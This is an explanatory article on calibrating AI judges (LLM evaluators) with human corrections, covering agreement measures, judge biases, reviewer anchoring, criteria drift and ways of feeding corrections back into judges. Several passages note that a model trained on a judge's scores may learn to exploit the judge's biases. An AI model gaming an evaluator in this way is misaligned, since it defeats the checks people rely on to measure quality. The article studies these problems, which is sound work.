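# Calibrating AI judges with human corrections, and the gap between measurable proxies and quality

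## AI judges and the people who correct them

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that evaluates the outputs of an AI system. It reads an output, usually with the question that prompted it, and returns a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two outputs. Papers also call it an evaluator, a verifier or an "LLM-as-a-judge". People check some of these verdicts and change the ones that look wrong. Each change is a human correction, whether or not the person gives a reason.

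Developers turned to AI judges because human review is slow and expensive. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, puts the price of one preference judgment at a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from an AI model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) report that human review covered only 10 to 15 customer conversations with automated voice agents in a full working day. The use of AI judges took hold in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between chatbot answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites that result but cautions that it does not establish reliability in every domain or at every level of risk.

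### Three forms and three uses

The simplest AI judge is a model given a paragraph of instructions. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a model act as an expert evaluator and rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, writing out its reasoning before giving a whole-number score. This requires no additional training, and anyone who can edit the paragraph can change the judge. For factual tasks, where the model's knowledge may be unreliable, the developer can add a reference answer for comparison.

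In a second form of judging, the AI judge compares two outputs and picks the better one. The order of the two can sway the verdict, so careful users run the comparison again with the order swapped, and commonly count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

The third form is pass or fail against a rubric, a written list of criteria that often carry weights. HealthBench, a widely used test of medical chat assistants, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 such criteria, some of which describe faults and cost the assistant points. The judge decides whether each criterion is met, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

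$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if it doesn't. They give an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. With one criterion of each kind, an output that misses only the important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

Developers use the verdicts to report how good a system is, as in a published benchmark, and to choose between versions, such as two models or two drafts of a system's instructions. They also use them as the reward in training, where the judge's mistakes do the most harm because training can build them into the system.

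That last use relies on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the scores they receive. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random and earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Over many attempts, it comes to repeat the actions that earned points. With a language model, each attempt is an answer to a question, and the score comes from a judge or a similar program. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Because training relies only on the score, the model learns to write bad answers if the judge gives them high marks.

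Gunjal and colleagues did this with a small open model and about 20,000 medical questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o mini scored them, and the scores were used to update the model. Training with a rubric written for each question produced a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with a bare 1-to-10 score. But GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of that gain may come from the model learning to suit that particular judge. A separately trained model, tested on multiple-choice science questions with known answers, had no such advantage, and its gain was at most 7%.

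### Quality, label, score and behaviour

People mix up four things when they discuss AI judges. Quality is what the people an output is meant to serve would value in it if they were informed and had thought it over. Nobody observes it directly. The human label is one person's verdict on one day. The judge's score is the AI model's verdict. User behaviour is what people do with the output, such as clicking, replying, following the advice or coming back. The last three are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for quality, and each tends to fail as a measure once people aim at it (Goodhart's law).

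Suppose a woman is five months pregnant and does not know she has early preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. She asks a health assistant whether she can keep lifting weights. The assistant replies, warmly and clearly, that she can, with lighter loads and plenty of rest. It does not tell her to avoid holding weights where they could drop on her abdomen, or that some conditions, including preeclampsia, make exercise risky.

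For her, the answer is very poor, because the second warning is the one she would have wanted most. The physician who grades the answer sees only the text and gives it 2 out of 4, calling the missing advice about falling weights a moderate omission. An AI judge with the 1-to-10 instructions gives it a 9, because what the answer contains is sound and well put. The woman taps the thumbs-up, goes to the gym and returns the next day with another question, so she looks satisfied in the usage data.

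The story is invented, but its two omissions come from a real example in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A clinician and an AI judge both marked an answer incomplete, the clinician because of the falling weights and the judge because of conditions such as preeclampsia. Only 24.6% of the shared "incomplete" verdicts in the study rested fully on the same reasons. The verdicts themselves also matched poorly. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges ranked them correctly between 49% and 66% of the time, depending on the judge and the dataset, when chance would give 50%. The study has two limitations. The strongest of its three judges was GPT-5 Mini, which is well short of today's best models, and for the HealthBench half of the data, the "clinician" verdict came from GPT-4.1 applying criteria that clinicians had written.

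How much an AI judge's scores differ from people's depends heavily on what it is judging, so an overall agreement figure can hide a judge that is fine on style but useless on safety. On the voice-agent conversations, Singh and colleagues found that human and AI scores were nearly the same for how efficiently the agent used its turns. On two safety measures in the telecom conversations, the human scores were three to six times the judges' scores. For user experience, the judges' scores were roughly double the human scores. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, cites a comparison in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators, and recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

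Human annotators disagree with each other, so their labels can't simply be treated as the truth. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two groups of physicians on the same 82,500 rubric decisions and found substantial but uneven agreement between them. Some of Singh and colleagues' annotators disagreed much more. For the same set of telecom conversations, three of them put the average number of turns the agent needed to recover from an error at 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0.

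User behaviour is an even weaker guide to quality when the user can't check the answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed lay readers a mix of doctors' answers and AI answers that four physicians had sorted by accuracy. Readers found the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and were inclined to follow them. In a later study, *But it sounded confident*, however, participants often recognised wrong advice, though they could miss errors when the condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk. Omissions are harder to notice than errors, as DeLucia and colleagues point out, because an answer with a warning missing gives the patient no sign that anything is wrong.

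*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) uses a framework from political science to keep these apart. One starts with a concept, such as a good medical answer, then chooses a definition, picks an indicator and produces scores. An AI judge is an indicator. Its scores are valid to the extent that they support conclusions about the concept, and the usual check, correlation with human labels, tests only part of that.

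### Measuring agreement

Research on corrections repeatedly uses three measures to compare an AI judge's verdicts with a person's. Exact-match agreement is the share of outputs on which the two give the same verdict. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the person's, regardless of which is higher. Rank correlation is how closely the judge's ranking of the outputs follows the person's. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

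Measures of agreement between a judge and a person can conflict. If a person scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 3, 4 and 5, exact-match agreement is zero and the mean absolute error is one point, but the rank correlation is a perfect 1. That judge would work well for choosing the best of the three answers but badly for reporting how good they are. It also isn't calibrated in the strict sense, which requires a given judge score to correspond on average to the human score it is meant to predict.

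Exact-match agreement can also make a poor judge look good. In DeLucia and colleagues' HealthBench sample, 77% of the answers counted as incomplete, so a judge that labeled every answer incomplete would be right 77% of the time. This is why HealthBench uses macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives the two verdicts equal weight. GPT-4.1 reaches a macro-F1 of about 0.71 against physicians' own grades. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reproduced that figure almost exactly when it used the same judge to grade Google's AI-written health summaries.

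### Known biases

Bias is the main reason people want to correct AI judges, because it doesn't cancel out over many outputs as random mistakes tend to. The problem gets worse when the judge supplies the reward for training. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that the system being trained may learn to exploit the bias instead of writing better answers.

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in AI judges, which favoured answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers from their own family of models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) credits Wu and Aji with a fourth, a preference for eloquent answers over more accurate ones. Later catalogues list up to a dozen biases.

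Position bias has nearly disappeared, at least in two-way comparisons. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of two answers and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same question was simply asked twice. The swap changed an extra 37 and 21 verdicts in every 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026. A similar bias remains in rubric scoring, where Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to favour score options at particular places in the list.

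Early AI judges favored padded answers, but all five judges in Lukassen and colleagues' 2026 paper penalize padding, enough to reject the better answer when it is padded. Correcting for a bias toward long answers may therefore make a current judge less accurate.

AI judges still tend to favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then had each model rank all eight answers, unsigned and in random order. Every model placed its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. This compares models only with each other, so it doesn't show whose ranking a physician would endorse. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using criteria that a program can check,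 such as "no commas". Some judges were still over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output that failed a criterion if it was their own. On HealthBench, the bias moved scores by up to 10 points, enough to reorder the leading models.

Style over substance is probably the largest of the four. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly favoured the formatted version. Two human readers, on a sample of 30 pairs, chose it only 57% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues found that rewriting an answer in an emotional tone also changes the verdicts of 2026 judges, and that this effect has not weakened since 2024.

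### The correction loop

A person who spots one of these failures can overrule the judge. LangSmith, a product from LangChain, which makes tools for building software on language models, offers a typical way to do this. The reviewer opens the judge's score, enters a new one and can add an explanation. If the judge works from examples, the software then inserts the explanation into the examples in the judge's instructions. For the weightlifting answer, the whole loop has five steps.

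1. Output. The assistant tells the pregnant woman that she can go on lifting.
2. Verdict. The AI judge reads the answer and gives it 9 out of 10.
3. Correction. A physician changes the 9 to a 4 and writes that the answer should have warned her about weights falling on her abdomen.
4. Changed judge. The developer adds the corrected case to the judge's instructions, or uses it together with many others to retrain the judge or adjust its scores. The judge now marks down answers that omit such a warning.
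5. Changed system. The developer picks the version of the assistant that the changed judge scores highest, or trains the assistant on the new scores. The assistant starts to mention falling weights, and its new answers go back to the first step.

Preeclampsia never entered the loop, because the physician didn't think of it and the woman didn't know to ask.

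## What a human correction records

The physician changed the weightlifting answer's score from 9 to 4 and wrote a sentence about falling weights. This correction shows only that one person preferred a different verdict, so it doesn't measure the judge's error. How much the developer can learn about quality from a correction depends on what kind it is and how the person arrived at it.

### Four kinds of correction

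A changed score is the quickest correction to make and the hardest to learn from, because it records the size of a disagreement but not the cause. If an answer must meet seven criteria to pass, a thumbs-down could mean any of 127 combinations of missed criteria (2⁷ − 1). *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks from people's grades. EvalGen uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades because grading every criterion takes time, but several people who tried it asked to grade each criterion separately.

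A score with a reason removes most of that ambiguity. The physician's note identifies a single fault, so the developer can look for it in answers the physician never read. Good reasons are hard to write, though. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked dietitians, maths teachers and lay people to write criteria for AI answers. Many had clear preferences but struggled to turn them into statements that a judge could check.

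A choice between two outputs records only which one was judged better, so it doesn't show whether both were dangerous. It carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits. Comparing every pair also takes many more judgments, since thirty outputs need thirty scores but make 435 pairs. Comparison is most useful for qualities with no natural scale. Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *EvalAssist*, had 15 machine-learning practitioners try both methods. The practitioners preferred scoring one output at a time when they wanted clarity and control, and comparing pairs when the criterion was subtle or subjective.

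The most informative correction is an edit of the output. If the physician had typed the missing warning into the answer, the developer would know what was wrong, where, and what a better answer looks like. An edit can still mislead, because the physician may also tidy a clumsy sentence, and the edit doesn't show which change mattered.

Richer corrections also take more work, and people respond by making fewer of them. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The screen presented each figure as an AI's work, but the researchers had written them all to control the errors. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, and the other half also had to type in the right ones. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms.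 Their overall accuracy was about the same as the other group's (68% against 66%).

### What a developer has to assume

To use corrections as evidence of quality, a developer has to assume four things about the people who made them:

1. They reached their verdicts independently of the judge.
2. They had a settled standard in mind.
3. They applied it in the same way to every output.
4. They saw a fair sample of the outputs that the judge will have to score.

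If all four hold and the people know the subject, the gap between their verdicts and the judge's is the judge's error, and closing it improves the judge. If any of the four fails, part of the gap comes from something other than the judge's error, and the judge learns that part too.

### Independence

On the usual review screen, reviewers see the judge's score and decide whether to keep it. This makes their corrections less independent, because people tend to stay near a number they have seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

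*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this sequence on 150 people from Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases, with witness statements that pointed to guilt or to innocence, and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The researchers scripted the assessments of a supposed AI system, making the first two correct and the third wrong. One group saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group judged first and saw the assessment afterwards. On the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's wrong assessment first.

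Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, builds on this experiment in the essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* Dietz argues that when people can see the judge's score, their corrections already contain some of the judge's opinion, so feeding those corrections back into the judge contaminates the signal meant to fix it. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), Dietz and colleagues call the extreme case the rubber-stamp effect, in which people trust the model's labels blindly and stop checking them.

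The essay overstates the findings of Agudo and colleagues when it cites them for the claim that people who see the machine's answer first usually agree with it blindly. In their first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7%) accepted the AI's wrong assessment. In the second, with 260 participants and three wrong assessments among nine cases, 24.2% of those who saw the AI's answer first accepted at least one wrong assessment, compared with 21.1% of those who judged first.

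An AI's wrong answer can still contaminate a human correction, because people can reject the answer without reaching the right one. When participants in the first experiment could confirm or modify the AI's wrong assessment, 58 changed it to the correct verdict and 67 moved only as far as "medium". The second experiment found the same partial influence on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong answer put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, while people who had already seen it put it at 28. This influence is harder to detect in a partial correction than in uncritical approval, because a partial correction looks like independent judgment in the log.

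Judging first did not protect the final verdict either. In the first experiment, people who judged first were 66.2% accurate before they saw the wrong assessment and 43.2% accurate afterward, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34.2%. Software that asks for an independent score therefore has to save it before showing the judge's score, and has to prevent the person from overwriting it, or the independent evidence is lost.

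*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how showing people a model's suggestions affects an evaluation of that model. Crowdworkers read 200 quotations from community conversations in New York about the pandemic and tagged them with themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each quotation, and a tag counted if three of them chose it. GPT-4's tags had an F1 score of 0.47, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, when compared with tags people had chosen unaided, and 0.79 when compared with tags from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The suggestions also changed how common some themes appeared. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination in the unaided tags, with 4 quotations, but had 19 in the assisted ones.

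People in that experiment worked no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident and agreed with each other more. Without suggestions, all five readers backed only 8% of GPT-4's tags. When the tags were already highlighted on the screen, all five backed 38%. When reviewers have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement may only reflect its influence, so it is weaker evidence than usual that the labels are reliable.

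The pull of an AI judge's mark on reviewers can depend on whether the mark is too harsh or too lenient. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers were shown which of the pupil's answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had. When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks missed the fair one by 1.4 points on average if the 5 was attributed to a colleague, and by an estimated 22% more if it was attributed to an AI. When the 5 was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference. Reviewers may therefore let an AI judge's harsh mark stand where they would have overruled a colleague's.

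Corrections also depend on who does the reviewing. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did, and people sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Making the first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others had no clear effect either.

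### The trouble with grading alone

Dietz accepts that hiding the judge's verdict until the person has given their own removes the anchoring, but objects that it leaves the person without support. Someone who has to reduce a long answer and a complex rubric to one number may misread a criterion or overlook a paragraph, and the next grader will make a different mistake. Dietz and colleagues call the result black-box labeling, because nobody can tell afterwards what the number stands for. Three of the nine practitioners who tried EvalGen couldn't keep all the criteria in their heads while they graded, even though the rubric was short and the outputs were only a few lines long.

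People working alone are especially likely to miss things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, annotators made their own judgments before they saw a language model's. When they applied a label, they were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But their recall was often around 0.5, so they missed about half of the cases where the label belonged. The true miss rate was probably lower, since the researchers measured it on texts where the annotators and the model had disagreed. Still, the model found some fairly obvious clues that the annotators had missed, such as the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is a vegetarian.

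That pattern is a poor match for health answers, where the dangerous fault is often an omission. It also suggests showing the person the judge's verdict and reasons after they have graded alone, since a second look can turn up what they missed. The first score is the one to compare with the judge's. The developer needs to store the result of the second look separately, because it is no longer independent.

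### Standards that move

Even a person who grades alone may not have a settled standard. The best-known evidence comes from EvalGen, in which a language model reads the developer's instructions to the system being tested and suggests criteria that the developer can edit. The model then writes several checks for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for an AI judge. Meanwhile, the developer grades outputs, and for each criterion EvalGen keeps the check that best matches the grades.

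Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use it on a system that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. As they graded, the practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two began by failing any output in which one of the extracted names was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both decided to pass those in which most names were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift, and they describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. They doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the practitioners kept adapting them to whatever the system produced.

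In a separate test, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an automatic tool that doesn't ask people for criteria. A model wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products, and two of the researchers graded 49 of them as bad. SPADE's nine checks caught about 24 of the bad descriptions (49%). EvalGen used criteria the researchers had chosen and only 16 graded outputs, and its four checks caught about 36 (73%). Both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions.

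SPADE had all 100 grades, 84 more than EvalGen, so having more grades can't explain EvalGen's lead. The more likely explanation is that people had chosen EvalGen's criteria, which would mean that a few sentences about what matters helped more than the 84 extra grades. The evidence for this is thin, however, because the same research team supplied the criteria and the grades, which makes a good match easier. On a second task, extracting information from doctor–patient calls, both tools caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

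Shankar and colleagues treat drift mostly as learning. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether some of it is closer to overfitting, in which a statistical model fits its training data so closely that it fails on new data. They worked with ten experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten lay people who had used such services. Each person wrote criteria for three tasks, once after reading only the task and again after reading three AI answers to it.

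Seeing the AI answers changed the criteria people wrote. Beforehand, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each. Criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. Some additions clearly drew on expertise, as when a dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling and added that answers should include neither. Others seem to copy what an answer did. After reading an answer that opened by stating whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should do this right away. Criteria from experts, lay people and five language models also grew more alike once they had all seen the same answers, much as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators did after seeing the same tags.

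Szymanski and colleagues advise developers to collect experts' criteria before showing them any output, and to bring the experts back later to look for errors and omissions. They did not test whether a judge built this way scores any better. A criterion that an expert adds after seeing output may apply only to that system's answers. A developer can check by trying it on answers from a different system. If the expert still cares about it there, it probably belongs in the rubric.

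### Consistency and the sample

A person with a firm standard may still apply it unevenly, and trying hard to be consistent can also distort their grades. One EvalGen practitioner twice gave an output a bad grade to match earlier grades, without believing the output was bad. Those two grades record the practitioner's memory of earlier grading rather than a judgment of the output. Ashktorab and colleagues saw practitioners revise both their own verdicts and the criteria while trying to align the judge with what they wanted. EvalGen's grading screen has a button marked "I'm Tired", and tiredness presumably affects grades too.

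The assumption of a fair sample is even weaker. Reviewers tend to see few outputs, and one EvalGen practitioner thought the tool should force everyone to look at 20 before choosing criteria. Reviewing more outputs would not solve the problem by itself, because people correct only the faults they notice. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two accepted ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people left it alone.

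A developer who collects corrections from such reviewers will have many examples of shallow mistakes, few of deep ones, and some "corrections" that replace a right answer with a wrong one. The corrections will also miss cases where the reviewer and the judge reach the same verdict for different reasons, as clinicians and judges often did in DeLucia and colleagues' study when both called an answer incomplete.

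### A score that falls from 4 to 2

In a hypothetical case, a physician scores a health assistant's answers from 1 to 5 without seeing the judge's scores. She gives the third answer, about exercise in pregnancy, a 4, then changes it to a 2 after scoring thirty answers. The log entry is the same whatever her reason was.

The developer should ask her, but people don't always know why they changed their minds. A better test is to put the unmarked answer into a later batch, along with several similar answers from early in the session.

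She may simply have misread it the first time and credited it with a warning that it doesn't contain. In that case she will give it a 2 again, and her scores for the other early answers will stay where they were. The developer should replace the 4 with a 2 and change nothing else. The judge needs the right label for this answer, and a new rule would be a mistake. (If she gives it a 4 again, the 2 was the slip.)

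Her standard may also have changed. For example, around the twentieth answer she may have read one that explained when to stop exercising and call a doctor, and realised that every answer on the subject should. Her scores for the other early answers without that advice will then also fall, while answers that include it will keep their scores. In this case the developer should give the judge the new rule in words, and has to regrade the answers scored before the change or discard those scores. Otherwise the judge will receive pairs of nearly identical answers scored 4 and 2, with no way to tell which score reflects her current standard.

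Before adopting the new rule, the developer should check that it isn't just a reaction to the series of outputs, since a decent answer can look poor after a dozen excellent ones. A colleague who has not read the thirty answers can help check this. If the physician explains the advice and the colleague agrees that it matters, the physician has learned something about the task.

The last possibility is that the correction reflects her taste. By the thirtieth answer, she may be tired of the assistant's chatty manner. She will then score chatty answers lower whatever their medical content, and other physicians who read the same answers will see no reason to do the same. What the judge should learn depends on who uses the assistant. Her taste is the right standard if the assistant drafts letters only for her. But if it serves thousands of patients, her 2 is one person's opinion of the style and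 should not lower the score for medical content.

All of this assumes she was working alone. If the judge's score of 2 was on the screen when she came back, anchoring could explain the change by itself.

### When graders disagree

Graders may disagree because their scores are noisy or because they want different things. Asking the same people to grade the same work again helps to distinguish the two causes. If two graders swap sides from one week to the next, better instructions or more graders will help. If one gives a 4 every time and the other a 2 every time, the disagreement is real, and an average of 3 would represent neither grader's view.

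In the EvalGen study, all nine practitioners had a rule against hashtags in the output. One of them took it to mean that if a tweet mentioned #Nike, the system shouldn't extract Nike at all, while another wanted Nike extracted without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same check for the character "#", which agreed with the second person's grades but not the first's. More grading would not have helped, because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the rule. The two people's disagreement wasn't apparent from the wording of the rule and emerged only when they applied it.

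Majority votes hide disagreement among graders. With five graders, a 3–2 split and a unanimous verdict produce the same label, so the judge learns to be equally sure of both. Schroeder and colleagues point out that on subjects such as hate speech, the spread of opinion can be what a researcher wants to know. Keeping the individual votes takes almost no extra effort. Recording who cast them also helps, since Szymanski and colleagues' experts concentrated on whether the content was right, and their lay participants on whether they could follow and use it. A dietitian and a client who score the same meal plan differently may both be correct about the part they are judging.

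### Writing down the facts first

Dietz proposes that experts stop scoring answers and instead list the pieces of information, called nuggets, that a good answer to each question must contain. An AI model then searches every answer for them. For the pregnant weightlifter, a physician might list lighter loads, plenty of rest, keeping weights away from the abdomen, and the conditions that make exercise risky. The assistant's answer contains the first two, so it gets 2 out of 4. The method has been in use for more than two decades, and RUBRIC and Auto-ARGUE are recent versions that use language models for the matching.

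Asking an expert to list the facts an answer must contain, before seeing any verdict, deals with several problems at once. The expert has no score to anchor on. The task also suits what experts do well unprompted. The dietitians in Szymanski and colleagues' study specified grams of protein and limits on added sugar before they had read any answers. When a score looks wrong, the cause is easier to find, because either the list lacks a fact, which the expert can add, or the model failed to recognise a fact that was in the answer, which the developer has to fix. Two physicians who disagree over whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 2 can probably agree on whether it must mention falling weights.

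The essay offers arguments but no trial comparing its approach with the practices it criticises. Matching is easier than grading, but it is still an AI model's judgment, and the HealthBench results show that such judgments can differ from physicians'. A list of required facts also can't catch a frightening tone or a false statement that nobody thought to forbid. The dietitian ruled out carb cycling only after an answer had recommended it. Experts would therefore have to keep reading outputs and revising their lists, which would bring back drift. Dietz and colleagues are working on software that marks the listed nuggets in each new answer, which would free the expert to look for what the list is missing.

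## Teaching the judge from corrections

A developer with a set of corrections can change the judge by adding the corrected cases to its prompt as examples, rewriting its rubric, or training the model on the corrections. (Another approach adjusts the judge's scores afterwards without changing the judge.) The three methods differ in how many corrections they need and how broadly each applies a correction beyond the original case.

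Suppose a woman tells a health assistant that she has found a lump in her breast and is terrified. The assistant replies with 900 words on possible causes, tests and survival rates. The AI judge scores the reply 8 out of 10, but a nurse lowers the score to 4 and writes "too long for a frightened patient". Later, a man who has just been diagnosed with cancer writes that he is frightened too, but that he copes better when he knows everything and wants a full account of his treatment options. He also gets 900 words, which is a good answer for him. The nurse's objection doesn't apply to his case, so the judge's score for his answer is a useful test of what it has learned from the correction.

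### Corrected cases as examples

Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, so the developer stores each corrected case with its question, answer, new score and reason. The software then copies some of these cases into the judge's prompt whenever the judge scores something new. According to LangChain, LangSmith, the review tool described earlier, inserts five cases by default and picks them at random if it has more. Random selection may include the nurse's correction when the judge is grading advice on sore throats and leave it out when it would help.

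A few dozen corrections are enough to start. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 30 human-labelled samples. With 20 of them in the prompt, the judge's average closeness to the human scores on the other ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Some of that gain may be luck, since ten samples is a very small test.

Choosing stored cases that resemble the new one should work better than choosing at random. Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) did this in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, which studied whether chatbots keep up an assigned manner (default, sarcastic or cold) over 100-turn conversations. Their AI judge had to score 90,000 replies. Five people first rated 36 replies, one for each combination of manner, subject and stage of the conversation, with a short reason for each rating. For each new reply, the software retrieved three of the 36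 by matching on those features. Only one stored reply can match on all three features, so the other two were near matches.

The judge saw all five ratings of each retrieved reply, with the reasons, rather than the average that most designs would show it. If two raters found a reply harmless and three found it cruel, the judge could read why. On replies held back for testing, its scores correlated with the raters' mean at between 0.88 and 0.97 for harm, negative emotion, inappropriateness and empathic language. For how human-like the chatbot seemed, the correlation was only 0.54. The raters also agreed with each other least on that question, and their reasons evidently weren't enough for the judge to predict their mean closely. The judge had the retrieved examples in all of these tests, so the results don't show how much the examples helped. Because the judge was scored against the mean, they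 also don't show whether it learned anything from the raters' disagreement.

Examples suit standards that people recognise but can't easily put into words, but the judge may match on the wrong feature. Wahi (2026) points out that an example can overfit simply by being copied, whereas an instruction overfits only by being too narrow. Wahi's field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, covers several months of automatic prompt improvement for contract review and code assessment. In Wahi's system, every example must be stripped of names and dates, rebuilt as an invented case, and accompanied by the principle it illustrates. If nobody can rewrite a case this way, it probably contained no general lesson.

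For the man's answer, the software may well retrieve the woman's case, since both patients are frightened and both answers are long and about cancer. The judge then has a precedent for giving his answer a 4. The retrieved case includes her question, which, unlike his, didn't ask for detail. A capable judge could use that difference to score his answer higher, but it might not. Storing his case next to hers, with a high score and a reason, would make the difference obvious.

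### Rewriting the rubric

A rubric line affects more judgments than an example because the judge is meant to apply it to every output. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoCalibrate, an early method for deriving rubric lines from human scores. GPT-4 reads a few outputs with the scores experts gave them and writes criteria that would explain the scores. Repeating this many times with different random samples produces a pool of draft rubrics. The software tests each draft on the scored outputs and keeps the ones that best match the experts' scores. It then shows GPT-4 the outputs on which a remaining draft was furthest from the experts and asks it to revise the draft, for example by changing or adding a criterion. The final rubric is the one that matches the experts' scores most closely.

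On two collections of news summaries, AutoCalibrate raised the rank correlation between a GPT-4 judge's scores and expert scores from 0.58 to 0.64 and from 0.49 to 0.53. The comparison favored AutoCalibrate because the original judge had no criteria. The gains show that a rubric fitted to expert scores is better than none, but not whether it is better than one an expert could write quickly.

Commercial tools now automate this kind of rewriting. Databricks' *Align judges with humans*, a guide to one of them, requires at least ten outputs rated by both the judge and a person. It recommends 50 to 100, at least 30% of them bad, which keeps a judge that passes everything from looking accurate. Databricks says the tool improves agreement by 30 to 50%, but this is the vendor's own figure and the guide doesn't describe a test behind it.

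Leaving people out and clarifying the rubric until several AI judges agree on what it means would be cheaper still, but it may not bring the judges closer to experts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this by finding the clauses on which judges disagreed and having them edited without using human labels. On a set of news summaries, the judges came to agree more with each other but no more with experts. On HealthBench and a third dataset, the edits made no clear difference. An edit can settle an ambiguous clause on a reading that experts don't share, and only human verdicts can reveal that.

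The nurse's remark might become the rubric line "Answers to frightened patients should be short". A judge that follows this line will mark down the man's answer every time. The line therefore suits him less well than the stored case does, but it is easier to fix, because anyone reading it can add "unless the patient asked for detail".

A developer can also turn one correction into both a rule and an example. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026), a DeepSeek model takes the judge's wrong verdict and the expert's comment and generates one general rule and one corrected example. The software checks the rule for conflicts with existing rules before adding it. That check would catch the nurse's line if the rubric already required the assistant to give as much detail as the user wants. Otherwise the software would add the line, because a rule can be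 far too broad without contradicting any existing rule.

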